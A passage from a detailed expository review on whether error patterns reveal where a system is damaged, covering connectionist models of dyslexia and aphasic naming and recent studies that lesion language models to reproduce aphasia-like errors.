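In 1995 David Plaut showed that a neural network could produce the same contrast without such a division. The network, which he and Shallice had built earlier, learned to turn the spelling of 40 words into their meanings and then into sounds. It represented each meaning as a set of active features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. Connections led from the spelling units through intermediate units to the meaning units. A loop of "clean-up" units then corrected small mistakes in the pattern of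 features.

The network relied more on the clean-up loop for concrete words, which have many features, and more on the direct connections from spelling for abstract words. When Plaut removed connections near the spelling units, performance usually fell more on abstract words, and when he removed connections to the clean-up units, it usually fell more on concrete words. But the network used both parts for both kinds of word. As McClelland and Lupyan note in *Commentary on Thomas*, this double dissociation would be evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words by standard neuropsychological reasoning.

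Damage at a single location could also have opposite effects in different cases. Malharin and colleagues tested this in a simpler network that had only spelling units and meaning units, with one set of connections from spelling to meaning and another among the meaning units. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each, which gave them 100 "simulated patients". They then removed random connections from these patients, starting with 10 percent of a set and going up to 80 percent.

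Damaging the connections from spelling to meaning made most networks do worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the opposite pattern. Damaging the connections among the meaning units made the networks do worse on concrete words, apart from a few borderline cases at low levels of damage. In these networks, then, a clear problem with abstract words would be good evidence of damage between spelling and meaning, but a problem with concrete words could come from either place. Similarly, an omission on the left of a Benton card is more informative about neglect than an omission on the right.

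Malharin and colleagues counted even a small difference between the two kinds of word as a disproportionate impairment, so some of their opposite cases may be little more than random variation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett make a related argument using another network with a single route and a single mechanism. They found that the network's apparent double dissociations were the two tails of one bell curve of performance. Researchers who publish case studies of the most striking patients would be choosing them from the tails of such a curve.

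Bullinaria doubts that Plaut's result overturns the older reasoning. The two damaged places in Plaut's network did contribute differently to reading the two kinds of word, so he thinks the disagreement is mostly about whether to call them modules. He also warns that very small networks can produce false double dissociations, because each unit has so much influence that it acts as its own module. In his simulations, these false double dissociations disappeared as he added units, leaving single dissociations that depended on how well the network had learned each kind of item.

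Errors concentrated on certain items may show what a system had learned least well, but very little about which part later failed. Bullinaria's networks usually learned regular items before irregular ones, and lost the irregular items first when he damaged the networks. But when irregular items appeared 20 times as often in training, the networks learned them faster than the rarer regular items and kept them longer. By changing the relative frequencies, he could give either type a large advantage without changing where the damage was.

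The philosopher and psychologist Chater argued that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for discovering the mind's structure, and that researchers need to weigh each case alongside other evidence. Even a single dissociation can help test a specific theory. For example, WB could read real words but not invented ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

### Estimating damage from naming errors

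Research on picture naming avoids some of these problems by starting from an explicit model of the task and working out which errors each kind of damage should cause. It provides probably the strongest case for reverse inference from error types. The errors come from people with aphasia, who may respond to a picture of a cat in several wrong ways:

| Response to a picture of a cat | Error type |
|---|---|
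| "dog" | Semantic: a word with a related meaning |
| "hat" | Formal: a word that sounds similar |
| "rat" | Mixed: a word related in both meaning and sound |
| "log" | Unrelated: a word with neither relation |
| "lat" | Nonword |

In 1997 the psychologist Gary Dell and colleagues published a computer model that predicts how often a speaker will make each type of error. It has units for features of meaning, for words and for speech sounds. Connections run both ways between meaning and words, and between words and sounds. At each time step, a unit keeps part of its previous activation and receives more from its neighbours. Leaving out random noise, the activation of unit *j* at time *t* is

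*a<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) = (1 − *d*) *a<sub>j</sub>*(*t* − 1) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t* − 1),

where *d* is the rate of decay and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the connection from unit *i*.

The model names a cat in two steps. First, the units for the cat's features receive a burst of activation, which spreads through the network. "Cat" normally becomes the most active word, but "dog" gains some activation because it shares features with "cat", and "hat" does because activation flows back from the sounds it shares with "cat". The model then selects the most active word. Second, that word receives its own burst of activation, which spreads to its sounds, and the model selects the most active sound for each position.

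When the intended word is "cat", selecting the wrong word in the first step can produce "dog" or "rat". A mistake in the second step can produce "hat" or "lat". Since the first step always selects a real word, a nonword such as "lat" must come from the second. "Hat" is less informative because it could come from either step.

The 1997 model represented aphasia with one connection strength and one decay rate for the whole network. In 2000 Foygel and Dell instead tried two separate connection strengths, *s* between meaning and words and *p* between words and sounds. Lowering *s* mainly causes wrong word choices, while lowering *p* mainly causes wrong sounds and so more nonwords.

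To diagnose a patient, researchers calculate the proportion of responses that are correct and the proportion that fall into each of the five error types. They run the model many times for each combination of *s* and *p*, record the same six proportions, and choose the combination whose proportions are closest to the patient's. Because the six proportions must add up to 1, five of them can vary freely, but researchers can adjust only two numbers to match them. The model can therefore fail to fit, which makes a good fit more meaningful.

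Error types can distinguish patients whose accuracy is the same. In the 1997 study, patients LH and IG each named 69 percent of the pictures correctly, but 15 percent of LH's responses were nonwords and 3 percent were semantic errors, compared with 2 percent and 9 percent of IG's. In the later version of the model, LH's errors suggest weaker connections between words and sounds, and IG's suggest weaker connections between meaning and words.

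Schwartz, Dell and colleagues tested the *s* and *p* version on 94 people with aphasia in 2006. It accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in their response proportions, which is impressive for a model with two adjustable numbers. But correct responses vary much more between patients than any single type of error does, so a model can reach a high overall figure by predicting severity well, even if it predicts the rarer errors less well.

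Ruml and Caramazza (2000), in *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access*, argued that the 1997 model fitted the data poorly, although an automatic method for choosing its parameters improved the fit. They also argued that even an accurate model would not support the conclusions Dell and colleagues had drawn, including the conclusion that aphasia results from damage throughout the naming system.

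Later work on the model supports this second objection. Foygel and Dell's version, with damage at two separate places, matched the same patients about as well as the version with damage everywhere, so researchers could not tell from the fit alone which account of the damage was right.

In their reply, Dell and colleagues defended using a deliberately simple model and argued that its value also depends on what it explains and predicts. A good test is whether the model predicts behaviour that was not used to fit it. In the model, repeating a spoken word requires only the step from words to sounds, so *p* should matter more than *s*. In 2007, Dell, Martin and Schwartz used values of *s* and *p* from naming to predict word repetition by 65 people with aphasia, with considerable success. This is better evidence that the values correspond to something real in the patients than a close fit to naming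 would be.

Even so, *s* and *p* refer to stages of processing, not places in the brain. A low *p* suggests that the patient has trouble getting from a word to its sounds, but it doesn't identify the lesion responsible. To link these stages to brain regions, researchers have compared the model's results with the locations of lesions in people with aphasia.

### Damage in different places, similar errors

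A small reading network gave a much less encouraging result. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Shallice trained it to produce the meanings of 40 short words from their spellings. The words came from five categories, such as animals and foods. The network had 28 letter units, 40 intermediate units, 68 units for features of meaning and 60 clean-up units. It was the forerunner of the network that Plaut used.

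Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections, or added noise to the connection strengths, at different places in the network. If the damaged network produced a pattern of features close enough to the meaning of one word, and clearly closer to it than to any other, they counted that word as the response. Otherwise they recorded an omission. Reading "cat" as "cot" was a visual error, "dog" a semantic error, "rat" a mixed error and "mug" an unrelated one.

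A visual or semantic error does not by itself show where a network was damaged. In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) report that visual, semantic and mixed errors all occurred more often than chance would predict after damage almost anywhere in the network. The one exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which the network tolerated best. Moving the damage from near the letters to near the meanings changed only the proportions, from relatively more visual errors to relatively more semantic ones.

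The clean-up loop explains how damage to the part of the network that handles meaning can cause a visual error. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so they initially produce fairly similar patterns in the meaning units. The network then pulls each pattern towards the nearest meaning it has learned, a stable end point called an attractor. Damage can shift the boundary between two attractors, so that the initial pattern for "cat" ends up at the meaning of "cot". The error looks visual even though the network processed the letters correctly.

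Many earlier theories assumed damage in at least two places to explain why patients with deep dyslexia make both visual and semantic errors. In the network, a single lesion could produce both, so we cannot infer the number of damaged parts from the number of error types a patient makes. The network may not fully explain deep dyslexia, however, because Plaut and Shallice mention three patients who made semantic errors but few if any visual ones.

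To test whether the result depended on the original network's design, Plaut and Shallice built a replica of that network and five alternatives with different connections and numbers of units. The table shows the errors that the alternative closest to the original made when damage left it reading between 15 and 85 percent of words correctly. The last row gives the proportions expected if a network answered with random words.

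| Damaged connections | Visual | Semantic | Mixed | Unrelated | Errors per 100 words shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 47% | 17% | 15% | 22% | 7.3 |
| Intermediate units to meaning | 30% | 37% | 17% | 17% | 3.7 |
| Clean-up units to meaning | 0% | 50% | 36% | 14% | 0.3 |
| None (random words) | 30% | 12% | 6% | 52% | – |

The random row is needed to interpret the others. After damage to the connections from intermediate units to meaning, visual errors made up 30 percent of all errors, the same share that random answers would produce. But random answers would include far more unrelated words, 52 percent instead of 17, so the ratio of visual to unrelated errors was about three times what chance predicts.

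Bayes' rule can show how well these proportions identify the location of the damage. Suppose the damage must be in one of the first two locations in the table, with each equally likely. A semantic error is 2.2 times as likely if the damage is in the location nearer to meaning, so observing one raises the probability of that location from 50 to 68 percent. A larger set of errors could provide much stronger evidence. If each error were independent evidence, a set of twenty with six visual, seven semantic, three mixed and four unrelated errors would favour the location nearer to meaning by about 8 to 1.

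It would be hard to collect that many errors from one damaged network. The word list has only 40 items, and damage nearer to meaning produced wrong words on 3.7 percent of them, or one or two per list. Most of the network's other failures were omissions. The percentages in the table are also averages over many lesions, so any one damaged network could have different proportions. The error types did contain information about where the damage was, but a single patient's test would usually provide too little of it.

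The severity of the damage can also change the pattern of errors. Plaut and Shallice found that more severe lesions produced a larger share of unrelated errors. Two networks damaged in the same place could therefore have different error profiles because one had lost more connections. A comparison between locations is fair only when the damage is about equally severe.

Plaut and Shallice also added a second network that turned meanings into speech sounds, and damaged that as well. Lesions to its main pathway, after the point where the network computes a word's meaning, produced errors much like those from lesions before that point, with a slightly stronger tendency towards semantic errors. Only damage to the clean-up connections for sounds produced a different pattern. The network still read about half of the words correctly, but nearly all of its failures were omissions rather than wrong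 words. Plaut and Shallice concluded that the occurrence of particular error types alone cannot show where a patient's lesion is.

One result from the original network is also a reason for caution about universality. When Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still read 75 percent of the food words but no more than 34 percent of the words in any other category. A neuropsychologist might have inferred a special component for food. Yet the same damage had no such effect in a second copy of the network, which had the same design and training but started from different random values and learned to use its parts differently.

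### Conditions for a reliable inference

Errors seem to identify the failed component more readily in Dell's model than in the reading networks, partly because only one step in Dell's model can produce a nonword. In the original reading network, the clean-up process turned many different faults into the same kinds of wrong word, and the scoring didn't allow nonwords. An error type is most useful when few components can produce it, so it helps to consider which components could have produced an error before asking which one usually does.

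The forward probabilities must come from cases where the location of the damage is known by other means. These cases should cover every suspected component, with damage of similar severity, and include ordinary causes of error such as fatigue or misunderstood instructions. The lesion studies described earlier do not report these probabilities for perseverations on the Benton test, so the 38 percent in the example above is only an illustration. The probabilities are easier to measure in neural networks because researchers can choose what to damage, as they have since done with modern language models.

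With those rates, the whole error profile is better evidence than the presence of one error type, provided that the test produces enough errors and the calculation accounts for error types that tend to occur together. The rates must also apply to the person being tested. Someone who uses an unusual strategy, or who has relearned a skill since the injury, may make the same errors as the people from whom the rates came, but for different reasons.

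Such a diagnosis should also predict something that the original errors do not show, as *s* and *p* did for word repetition. If a patient's perseverations come from poor control over old responses and not from poor memory, the patient should make fewer of them when no earlier card can interfere. A clinician could test this by showing the same designs one at a time, on separate days, and checking whether the patient still gets them wrong.

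## What errors appear when parts of a language model are damaged on purpose?

Researchers can damage a language model on purpose and measure how likely damage to a given part is to cause a given error, which studies of patients rarely report. They can also hide the location of the damage and test whether it can be worked out from the errors alone, as two groups did in 2026.

These experiments mostly take their error types from aphasia tests, because the models produce text rather than drawings. So they test the reasoning behind the Benton hints more than the hints themselves, although perseveration appears in both kinds of test.

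### Attention damage and feed-forward damage

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of components. It tested five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about 1 billion weights, by damaging one weight matrix in one layer at a time. Each layer has seven of these matrices. Four belong to the attention part. The query and key matrices determine which positions in the text a token draws on, and the value and output matrices carry information from those positions. The other three, called gate, up and down, belong to the feed-forward part.

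The researchers set 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a matrix's weights to zero. The damaged model then answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a written test with tasks such as describing a scene, repeating a sentence and answering simple questions. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms. This produced 112,426 scored answers from damaged models.

Both kinds of damage caused about the same number of symptoms. At least one appeared in 59.4 percent of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8 percent after attention damage. To compare the mixture of symptoms, Roll and colleagues paired lesions in the same model and layer with the same severity. They calculated the average difference Δ<sub>*i*</sub> in the rate of each symptom *i*, and combined the differences into one distance:

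*d* = √(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Δ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>2</sup>).

The distance between the average error profiles for damage to feed-forward matrices and damage to attention matrices was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. The distance was 8.05 points when the researchers removed matrices completely. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest distance. The distance stayed above 3 points after the researchers controlled for the total number of symptoms. This is good evidence that the location of the damage affects the average error profile.

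The individual symptoms are much less informative. The table shows the six largest differences. A positive number means the symptom was more common after feed-forward damage.

| Symptom | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 2.72 | 1.55 to 3.95 |
| Off-topic answer | 1.36 | 0.10 to 2.69 |
| Fixed phrases produced automatically | 1.05 | 0.07 to 2.06 |
| False starts | 0.98 | 0.53 to 1.45 |
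| Perseverations | 0.86 | −0.39 to 2.08 |
| Short, simplified sentences | 0.79 | 0.16 to 1.43 |

Unclear meaning alone accounts for more than half of the squared distance. Only unclear meaning and false starts remained significant after correcting for the 21 symptoms tested. The interval for perseverations includes zero, so perseveration did not reliably separate the two kinds of damage even on average.

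All six differences are in the same direction, and no symptom was a comparably strong sign of attention damage. Roll and colleagues write that attention damage mainly impairs phonology (the sound structure of words) and fluency, but false starts, which they count as a fluency symptom, were more common after feed-forward damage.

The results also depend on which model scores the answers. A second model, Gemma 4, scored some of the same answers and also found different profiles for the two kinds of damage, but the differences were not in the same symptoms. A third scorer, from the Qwen family, agreed with Gemini little more often than chance, with a kappa of .026, far below even the agreement of human scorers on size errors in the Benton test. So the evidence that the two profiles differ is stronger than the evidence about which symptoms differ.

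### Repetition loops and decoding settings

In these models, a perseveration is usually a repetition loop, which can follow damage to either the attention or the feed-forward part. After losing a key matrix, which belongs to the attention part, one Gemma model described a scene by writing "The boy is pushing the girl" again and again. Removing an up matrix, which belongs to the feed-forward part, led to endless repetition of "I was a little bit of a".

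Whether a loop appears also depends on how the software picks tokens. In their main experiment, Roll and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and no repetition penalty. They then tried 25 combinations of temperature and repetition penalty on a Gemma model with the same kinds of damage. Gate damage produced loops mostly at low temperatures without a penalty, and it produced none at a temperature of 0.7 and a penalty of 1.2. An analyst who saw only those loop-free outputs would record no perseveration, even though the weights were just as badly damaged.

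Changing the decoding settings can change the rest of the profile too. For three of the seven matrices, the researchers compared profiles under greedy decoding with those under random sampling with a repetition penalty. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two profiles have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.68 for gate damage and 0.67 for up damage, but only 0.07 for key damage. A table of typical errors for key damage under greedy decoding would therefore be almost useless for a system that samples its tokens.

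Loops are a poor sign that a model is damaged. When the models wrote connected text, repetition loops, fixed phrases and off-topic answers had an average rate of 33.4 percent after damage and 32.3 percent without it. Together, these symptoms are almost no evidence of damage, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. The average includes many lesions that had little effect, and some lesions did cause far more loops. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 11 models, applied a repetition penalty of 1.25 throughout because some of the undamaged models looped without it.

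### Depth, model size and human patients

The symptoms also depended on which layer the researchers damaged. Roll and colleagues found that missing function words (such as "the" or "of"), missing word endings and simplified sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers. Several problems with meaning also peaked in the first half of the model. False starts and sound-like errors, such as nonwords close to the right word, peaked about 60 percent of the way through the model, and damage beyond about 70 percent had almost no effect.

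This order surprised the researchers, who had expected problems with meaning to come from later layers than problems with the form of words. They suggest that later layers may specialise in turning a planned message into text. But the evidence for the late peaks is thin, because phonological symptoms appeared in only 0.2 percent of the damaged models' answers on average. The analysis shows where each symptom was most common relative to its own range, so even a very rare symptom has a peak.

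Larger models tolerated more damage. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, ablating a single layer caused no symptoms the test could detect. Symptoms appeared when the researchers damaged several layers at once. With a quarter of the gate weights set to zero, 41 percent of answers contained repetition loops, compared with 2 percent after the same damage to key matrices. Models trained to follow instructions had 81 percent fewer symptoms than their base versions, although the proportions of each symptom type were similar. A normal error profile therefore doesn't show that every component is intact, particularly in a large model.

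The researchers used the same symptom list to score 6,000 samples from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech from healthy speakers and people with aphasia.

| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic answer | 31.6% | 39.4% |

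The symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human samples, but only three pairs did in the models' answers. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. People and models did not do identical tasks, but the difference went in the same direction when the researchers compared only narratives with connected text. The brain lesion that tends to cause a symptom is therefore a poor guide to which damaged part of a language model causes it.

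### Matching the naming errors of stroke patients

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) at the University of South Carolina reached a more optimistic conclusion with picture naming, the task that Dell's model describes. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, they damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text as input. They left its vision system intact and changed one of its language model's 40 layers at a time.

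Instead of deleting weights, they added noise. They chose between 10 and 100 percent of the layer's 5,120 units and replaced each weight *w* connected to them with

*w*′ = *w*(1 + *ε*),

where *ε* is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation *σ* between 1.1 and 2.0. Even the lowest setting reverses the sign of about 18 percent of the affected weights. The layers, proportions and noise levels made 4,000 settings. The researchers ran each one 50 times with different randomly chosen units, for a total of 200,000 damaged models.

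Each damaged model named pictures from the Philadelphia Naming Test, which has 175 line drawings. A trained classifier sorted the answers into seven types: correct, semantic, formal, mixed, unrelated, neologism (an invented word) and no response. For each of 278 stroke patients, the researchers then searched for a damaged model that matched. A type matched if the model's count and the patient's count differed by no more than a tolerance based on how much people's scores vary when they retake the test.

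For 97.8 percent of the patients, at least one damaged model matched six or more of the seven categories, and for 79.5 percent, at least one matched all seven. These figures use the best of the 50 runs. Using the median result instead, with the same layer, proportion and noise level, lowered the match rate for at least six categories to 55.8 percent. Which units happened to receive the noise therefore made a large difference.

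A high match rate is less impressive when there are many models to choose from and the tolerances are wide. The tolerance for neologisms, for example, was about 23 answers, while the average patient produced 14. One randomly chosen setting matched 13.4 percent of the patients on at least six categories. If every patient had that chance of matching each new setting, 30 independent tries would match almost 99 percent of them. The actual rate would rise more slowly because some patients are harder to match than others, but the researchers had 200,000 models to search.

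Trying more profiles raises the chance of a match, so the researchers compared equal numbers of real and artificial profiles. Five settings drawn at random from the damaged models included a match for 34.9 percent of patients. Five artificial profiles, generated from the statistics of the model's errors, included one for 25.8 percent. The model's actual combinations of errors improved the match rate by about 9 percentage points, or a factor of 1.35. When only five of the seven categories had to match, this advantage disappeared, with rates of 62.7 and 63.4 percent.

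Even the 9-point difference is hard to interpret, because the paper describes the artificial profiles inconsistently. The main text says they keep each category's distribution but not the correlations between categories, whereas the supplement says they keep the correlations. Either way, the fair comparison is between 34.9 and 25.8 percent. The 97.8 percent figure mainly shows that the damaged models can produce a wide range of profiles.

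Damage to LLaVA rarely produced formal errors, in which a similar-sounding real word replaces the correct one, such as "hat" for "cat". These errors made up at most about 3.5 percent of answers when the researchers averaged over layers, compared with about 38 percent among patients whose most common error was formal. This may be because LLaVA builds its answers from written tokens and does not look up words by their sound.

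A follow-up study, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the same pictures were hard for patients and damaged models, since two systems could each make 20 semantic errors on entirely different pictures. In data from 88 patients, the pictures that patients named correctly tended to be the ones the models named correctly, with a moderate correlation of about 0.50. Semantic, mixed, unrelated and nonword errors also tended to occur on the same pictures in both. Formal errors and neologisms did not, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.08.

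The researchers had predicted these two exceptions because LLaVA has no stage for assembling speech sounds. Their earlier study had already found too few formal errors, so that prediction was not blind. The match in overall profiles did not extend to individual pictures, where the most common error type, leaving aside failures to respond, was never the same for the patients and the model.

### When severity looks like location

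In LLaVA, the type of error depended on both the layer and the amount of noise. Yang and colleagues found that as they increased the damage to the last ten layers, correct answers gradually gave way to semantic errors and then to neologisms. Damage to the first ten layers soon led to neologisms or no response, with few semantic errors in between. On average, the model still named 71.9 percent of pictures correctly after damage to its last layer, but only 20.2 percent after damage to its first.

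A large number of neologisms could therefore result from severe damage to a late layer or milder damage to an early one. An analyst who assumed that two lesions were equally severe would mistake a difference in severity for a difference in location.

The follow-up study suggests why the error types change in this order. Before the model gives an answer, it has a probability for each of about 32,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues measured how evenly it spread this probability, using a quantity called spectral flatness. Flatness is close to 0 when a few tokens have nearly all the probability and equals 1 when every token is equally likely. The averages for the eight types of answer were:

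| Answer | Spectral flatness |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.27 |
| Semantic error | 0.39 |
| Mixed error | 0.39 |
| Unrelated word | 0.59 |
| Formal error | 0.65 |
| No response | 0.70 |
| Nonword resembling the target | 0.75 |
| Neologism | 0.83 |

With a little damage, the model still gives higher probabilities to a small group of related words, so it may answer "dog" for a cat. With more damage, the probabilities are spread so evenly that the answer may not be a word at all. On this account, the error types mostly reflect how severely the model is disrupted, and the same amount of noise disrupts it more in some layers than in others. A higher temperature also spreads the probabilities more evenly, so an even spread is not specific to damage.

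Severity also affects the comparison between attention and feed-forward damage. When Roll and colleagues compared lesions at neighbouring levels of severity, such as 50 and 75 percent of a matrix, the profile typically shifted by 3.68 points, almost exactly as much as the average difference between attention and feed-forward damage. Telling the two kinds of damage apart from a profile therefore requires knowing the severity, which is usually unknown in a real fault.

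### Broca-like and Wernicke-like damage

Two well-known syndromes allow a coarser test. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful and ungrammatical phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to create both in two related models, OLMoE and OLMo. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. OLMo is dense, meaning it uses its whole feed-forward part for every token. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) had already reported similar syndromes in a mixture-of-experts model.

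The researchers first trained copies of each model on 313 transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia or 63 from people with Wernicke's aphasia. They ranked the experts, or groups of neurons in the dense model, by how much they contributed to learning each style. Then they returned to the original models and overwrote the weights of the highest-ranked units with random numbers, from the top 0.5 percent up to the top 2 percent. In OLMoE, 2 percent is about 20 of the 1,024 experts.

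A separate classifier, trained on patient transcripts, judged whether the trained copies had learned the intended style:

| Training transcripts | OLMoE outputs with the intended style | OLMo outputs with the intended style |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 85% | 80% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 90% | 95% |

These rates are high, but they come from models trained to imitate patients, not from damaged ones. They show that the two styles can be told apart in text, but provide little evidence about whether damage produces them.

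The main measure for the damaged models was the Aphasia Quotient, a total score from 0 to 100 on a standard clinical battery. Wang and colleagues used only the items that work as text. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, just above the clinical cutoff of 93.8, so even a slight decline would count as aphasia. Damage to the selected units lowered the score more than damage to the same number of random units, which shows that the selected units mattered for language.

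In the dense model, the scores after Broca and Wernicke damage converged as the damage increased. In OLMoE, Wernicke damage lowered the score faster, and the gap was widest at around 2 percent. The researchers concluded that a mixture-of-experts model keeps the two functions more separate. However, the Aphasia Quotient measures severity, like the total number of errors on the Benton test, so comparing how much two lesions lower it doesn't show whether they cause the same errors.

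The researchers' direct evidence about error types is the models' answers to "How are you today?". After Broca damage, OLMoE replied only "Yes". After Wernicke damage, OLMo replied "You are not an AI model." These examples fit the two syndromes, but one prompt cannot show how often each lesion has its intended effect. The researchers also reported that Broca damage made OLMo repetitive and that Wernicke damage could lead to repetitive fragments, so repetition would not distinguish the two lesions.

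In *Language Impairment as a Lens*, the researchers searched for lesions by their effects. They worked with attention heads, the units that run in parallel within a layer's attention part. A damaged model retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and a classifier estimated how closely the text resembled each type of aphasia. Their method has three steps:

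1. Switch off each head alone, and rank the heads by how strongly the resulting text resembles the target type.
2. Switch off heads together in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 50 percent.
3. Restore every head that turns out to be unnecessary.

They tested the method on seven models, two tasks and three targets: Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type. It reached the target in 38 of the 42 combinations. The other four produced what the researchers called model scrambles, such as loops or stray brackets, which do not resemble human aphasia. Methods that relied on patient transcripts instead of the classifier reached the target in at most 10 combinations. The researchers used the same classifier to guide the search and to measure its success, but human experts agreed with its labels for 90 percent of the damaged models' answers.

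This is strong evidence that some lesion can produce each syndrome-like style, but not that the style identifies the lesion, because the researchers kept changing the lesion until the text looked right. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that the sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably, so the same head could contribute to more than one syndrome.

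### Finding the damaged part from one profile

All these results concern average differences or the best matches from a search, not the diagnosis of a single case. In an appendix, Roll and colleagues tested the simplest such diagnosis, whether a classifier could tell if the damage was in the attention or the feed-forward part.

They trained the classifier on some of the models and tested it on another. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for the two kinds of damage, was 55.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was 55.0 percent when they held out a whole model family and 57.1 percent when they held out one level of severity. If the classifier were equally accurate for both kinds of damage, a "feed-forward" result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, which would raise the probability of feed-forward damage from 50 to 55 percent.

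This weak result is compatible with the highly significant difference in averages. Each profile came from only 20 prompts, so a single answer could change the rate of a symptom by 5 percentage points, more than any of the average differences in the first table. The researchers also paired attention lesions with feed-forward lesions in the same layer that disturbed the model's next-token predictions by similar amounts. The profiles in a typical pair differed by 28.3 points. Most of that difference was random or specific to the two lesions, so it averaged out over many pairs. A longer test would reduce the random variation, but not the differences between individual lesions.

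In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the damaged layer, the proportion of damaged units and the noise level from LLaVA's naming errors. They trained and tested it on 4,840 damage settings. For each setting, the network received 166 measurements, including the rates of the seven answer types, the model's confidence and the wording of the answers, which is much more information than a list of error types.

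| Prediction | Result | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact layer | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| Within 5 layers | 77.6% | 27.5% |
| Within 10 layers | 88.4% | 52.5% |

The errors clearly contained information about the location of the damage, but usually only enough to narrow it to about 11 neighbouring layers out of 40. The network estimated severity better, accounting for 57 percent of the variation in the proportion of damaged units and 32 percent in the noise level. Given only the error rates and five figures calculated from them, it estimated the proportion nearly as well but located the layer less well.

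The researchers then checked each diagnosis by damaging a fresh copy of LLaVA as the network had predicted. In 81.4 percent of cases, the new error profile closely matched the original. But profiles from the wrong layer matched about as often as profiles from the right one, so reproducing a failure is weak evidence of its location.

Location still made some difference, though less than the amount of damage, and an error of a few layers hardly mattered. In a repeat of the check, 79.9 percent of the profiles matched closely. The rate fell to 62.8 percent when Yang and colleagues replaced the predicted layer with a random one but kept the predicted amount of damage, and to 42.4 percent when they kept the predicted layer but used the average amount of damage.

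The earlier matching study has the same ambiguity. For six representative patients, Yang and colleagues compared the lesion with the best single match to the lesion with the best median result. Both lesions matched at least six of the seven categories for every patient. For one patient, the two lesions were in layers 10 and 34. For the other five, they were one to eight layers apart, which again suggests that errors may indicate a lesion's rough depth more often than its exact layer.

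Error profiles may be more informative about stroke patients. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) trained statistical models to predict brain damage from patients' errors in picture naming and a broader set of language tests. For some of the 24 language regions tested, the predictions were moderately to highly accurate in patients who were not in the training data. Part of that accuracy may come from severity, since a larger stroke tends to damage more regions and cause more errors. The statistical models also had a different task, since they estimated the amount of damage in each region, whereas the network for LLaVA had to pick one layer out of 40.

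## Does one kind of error in a working model have one cause?

Most wrong answers from language models come from models that nobody has damaged, so researchers look for the causes in the models' mechanisms rather than in a lesion. A mechanism is the series of steps by which particular attention heads and neurons turn an input into an output. An error type helps with diagnosis if it usually comes from one mechanism, or if its details vary with the mechanism that produced it.

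Researchers can study a mechanism with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as the next digit of a sum, from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Interventions give stronger evidence. Researchers ablate some of the activations, or replace them with activations from another run, and check whether the answer changes as their theory predicts.

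### Repetition loops

Two loops can be identical word for word and still arise differently. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied this in three Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. They gave the 1.4-billion-weight model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue with greedy decoding. It fell into a loop about 82 percent of the time. For each loop, they made a second prompt from two copies of the repeated text. The model kept copying the text, so this copying prompt led to the same output as the natural one.

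After a natural prompt, the model gave the loop a high probability from the start, but after a copying prompt the probability began low and rose sharply around the second repetition. Two attention heads favoured the repeated text after both kinds of prompt, a third did so only after natural prompts, and a fourth only after copying prompts.

The researchers also replaced greedy decoding with random sampling. If the prompt already contained several repetitions, loops from copying prompts usually kept the same words, while loops from natural prompts often turned into loops of other words. Changing the decoding settings might therefore distinguish two causes that can't be told apart from the original output.

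Some of the difference in confidence comes from the choice of prompts. Mahaut and Franzon kept only the natural prompts that had led to loops, but they started measuring the copying condition after a single copy of the text, when nothing yet suggested that it would repeat. They also inferred each head's role from its output, without switching any heads off. In the smallest model, both conditions relied mainly on the same two heads, so the separation may not exist in every model.

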